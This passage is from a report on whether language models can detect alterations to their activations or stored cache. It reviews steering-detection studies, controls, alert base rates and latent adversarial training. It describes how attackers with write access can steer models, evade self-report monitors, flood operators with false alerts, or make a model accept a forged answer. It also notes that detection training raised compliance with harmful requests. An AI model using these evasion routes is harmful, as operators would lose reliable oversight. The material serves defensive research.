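| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 → 43.3 | 33.0 → 42.6 |

The trained models were better at reporting the change but worse at resisting it. Part of the increase in wrong answers comes from the scoring, because untrained models often wrote gibberish under strong steering, and gibberish did not count as the chosen answer. But training also weakened refusals. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests after training, up from 1 per cent before.

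Gemma lost the most ability. Its score fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent on MMLU, the general knowledge test, and from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent on school maths problems. Applying only 70 per cent of the training's change to the weights raised these scores to 67.0 and 66.5 per cent, with detection at 77 per cent. The Qwen models lost less ability.

None of the models raised a false alarm in 125 unaltered trials, so the true rate could be as high as 2.4 per cent. In another test, which varied the vector's position in the prompt, Gemma's false-alarm rate was 4 to 6 per cent.

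Detection also depended on the vector resembling those used in training. Gemma detected 64 to 96 per cent of vectors from five other methods that gave similar directions, but only 1 to 9 per cent of same-sized vectors from three methods that gave less similar directions. An attacker would have no reason to use only vectors similar to those in training.

### What the controls rule out

A "yes" can have causes other than altered activations. Each control tests one of them.

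| Control | Other explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with no vector | The model says "yes" regardless | Few or no false alarms in most assistant models |
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | The vector pushes every answer towards "yes" | No increase in Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Random vectors | Any disturbance of that size produces a report | The trained Gemma 2 9B reported only 6 per cent |
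| Removing the vector before the question | The model is reacting to a change still in progress | Some models still detect the change |
| Changing only the prompt | Unusual text produces the same report | Models often report an injection |

*Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) adds the last control, a set of trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were left unchanged. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injected" or "not injected", it answered "injected" in 48.5 per cent of these trials, compared with 10.9 per cent of trials with real injections.

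Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the question, Llama-3.1-70B classified 40 per cent of real injections correctly and attributed 38 per cent to prompt manipulation. The researchers conclude that there is no evidence that the reports track interventions on hidden states in particular, since a general sensitivity to irregularities would explain the reports equally well. They do not conclude that models lack the ability, and they think training could probably teach a model to distinguish these interventions from other irregularities. They had no access to the internals of the Claude models, so outsiders have not yet tested the Claude result.

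Two more of their controls concern a different experiment, in which models predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to internal state. When the researchers shuffled the original labels so that they no longer matched the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always guessing the more common label. These results weaken the general case for introspection, but these two controls did not test whether models can detect steering.

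Even without deep introspection, a model that raised a general alarm for irregular internal state would be useful to an operator if ordinary requests seldom set it off. The Gemma result is discouraging here, though the comparison is uneven, because the prompt consisted of some 18 sentences about a single obsession and stronger vectors are easier to detect. If strange text triggers reports, any user could flood the operator with false alerts. Text can also hide a real change. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's tests, the trained Gemma's accuracy fell to 70 per cent when the system prompt suggested a different concept.

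### Changes left in the cache

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to cache tampering. The researchers fixed the text of a conversation's first exchange in advance and applied a vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed that exchange. They removed the vector before asking the question, so any trace of it was in the stored keys and values.

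With a plain question, the average probability of a "yes" was 0.3 per cent after an injection and 0.2 per cent without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier state, the probabilities rose to 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without one. But the same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, which is worse than guessing. An operator would have to find a suitable wording for each model by trial and error.

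The change was easier to see inside the model than in its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 per cent a few layers before the end, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. An operator who hosts the model could monitor the layers before the drop instead of relying on the answer, but the researchers did not test this on ordinary traffic.

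That study also did not test a replaced cache, because it added one of nine known concepts to state that still came from the right text. The espresso experiment substituted normal state for a different text, so the model may have had nothing irregular to report. None of these self-report studies tested flipped bits, reused passages with traces of another user's text, caches translated between models, or changes that an attacker had designed to escape detection.

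A model asked whether its activations were altered must also answer using those same activations. In one test, Lindsey planted an out-of-place word as Claude's reply, and Claude normally disowned it. When he also added the word's vector to the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as intentional. Someone with this access might therefore get a model to accept a forged answer as its own.

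### How many alerts would be real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when tampering is rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 request in 100,000 is altered, that the model detects 90 per cent of alterations, and that it raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of normal requests. The probability that an alert is real is

$$P(\text{altered} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.9 \times 0.00001 + 0.001 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.0089$$

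or about 1 in 112. In 10 million requests, there would be 90 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones, and the model would miss 10 alterations.

The cache experiment measured worse rates than these assumed ones, with 39.9 per cent detection and 0.8 per cent false alarms. At those rates, only about 1 alert in 2,000 would be real. For half the alerts to be real at 90 per cent detection, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 110,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low, researchers would need roughly 330,000 unaltered trials without a single false alarm. The studies of Claude and the trained models ran 100 and 125 respectively.

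False alerts matter less if checking them takes little computation. The server could respond to each alert by recomputing the answer from the text on another machine, which in the illustration would add only about 0.1 per cent to the work. But asking the question on every request also adds work, and a checksum on stored cache blocks catches later changes without involving the model.

Self-reports would be more useful when an operator already suspects a particular machine. If 1 request in 100 on that machine were altered, about 90 per cent of the same illustrative detector's alerts would be correct. Grouping alerts by machine and cache block would also help, since one damaged shared block can affect thousands of requests.

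### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models recover from steering without special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while a vector pushed them towards an unrelated topic. In 3.8 per cent of trials, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer. The four smaller models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Instructing Llama to stop and return to the topic if it strayed raised its rate to 14.8 per cent.

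No such restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering, so a restart is a more specific warning sign than an answer to a direct question. But the trials used only 38 different prompts, so they cover little of the variety in real traffic.

Much of this recovery seems to come from the model reading its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for a steered one. Recovery of this kind offers little protection for a one-word approval, where there is no earlier text to correct. Training a smaller Llama on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. Recovery can also counteract steering that an operator applies on purpose, because the model cannot distinguish it from an attack.

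### Training on altered activations

A more direct approach is to alter the activations during training and teach the model to answer correctly anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this to remove hidden triggers from models and to defend against types of attack left out of training. In simplified form, the training solves

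$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here *f* is the lower part of the model, which turns the input *x* into activations, and *g* is the upper part, which turns the activations into an answer. The inner step finds the change δ to the activations that most increases the error *L*, measured against the desired answer *y*. The outer step adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error. The limit ε keeps δ small, but an attacker with write access can make larger changes.

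Later work has adapted the method to particular behaviours and made it more efficient. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the change to the activations pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement about its personality, and the training teaches it to disagree. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) avoids updating all of the model's weights.

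*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used random changes to activations instead of searching for the worst one. It concentrated on the layers where such changes had most often led to harmful answers. The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Model | Attack success | School maths | Common-sense questions |
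|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57 → 22 | 76 → 75 | 72 → 68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 29 → 9 | 91 → 87 | 84 → 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 → 28 | 82 → 79 | 78 → 78 |

The benefit varied widely, and Llama-3.1-8B gained little. The loss of ability was small partly because Gu and colleagues blended the trained weights with the original ones and chose a mix that kept the common-sense score within 5 points. The test cases were new but used the same kind of random change as the training, so the results don't show whether the models would resist a change that an attacker has calculated.

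Building the desired behaviour into a model from the start has not solved this either. *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) trained models to respond to built-in controls during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In tests on 50 concepts, an attacker who could alter the activations weakened these controls about as much as they weakened steering added after training.
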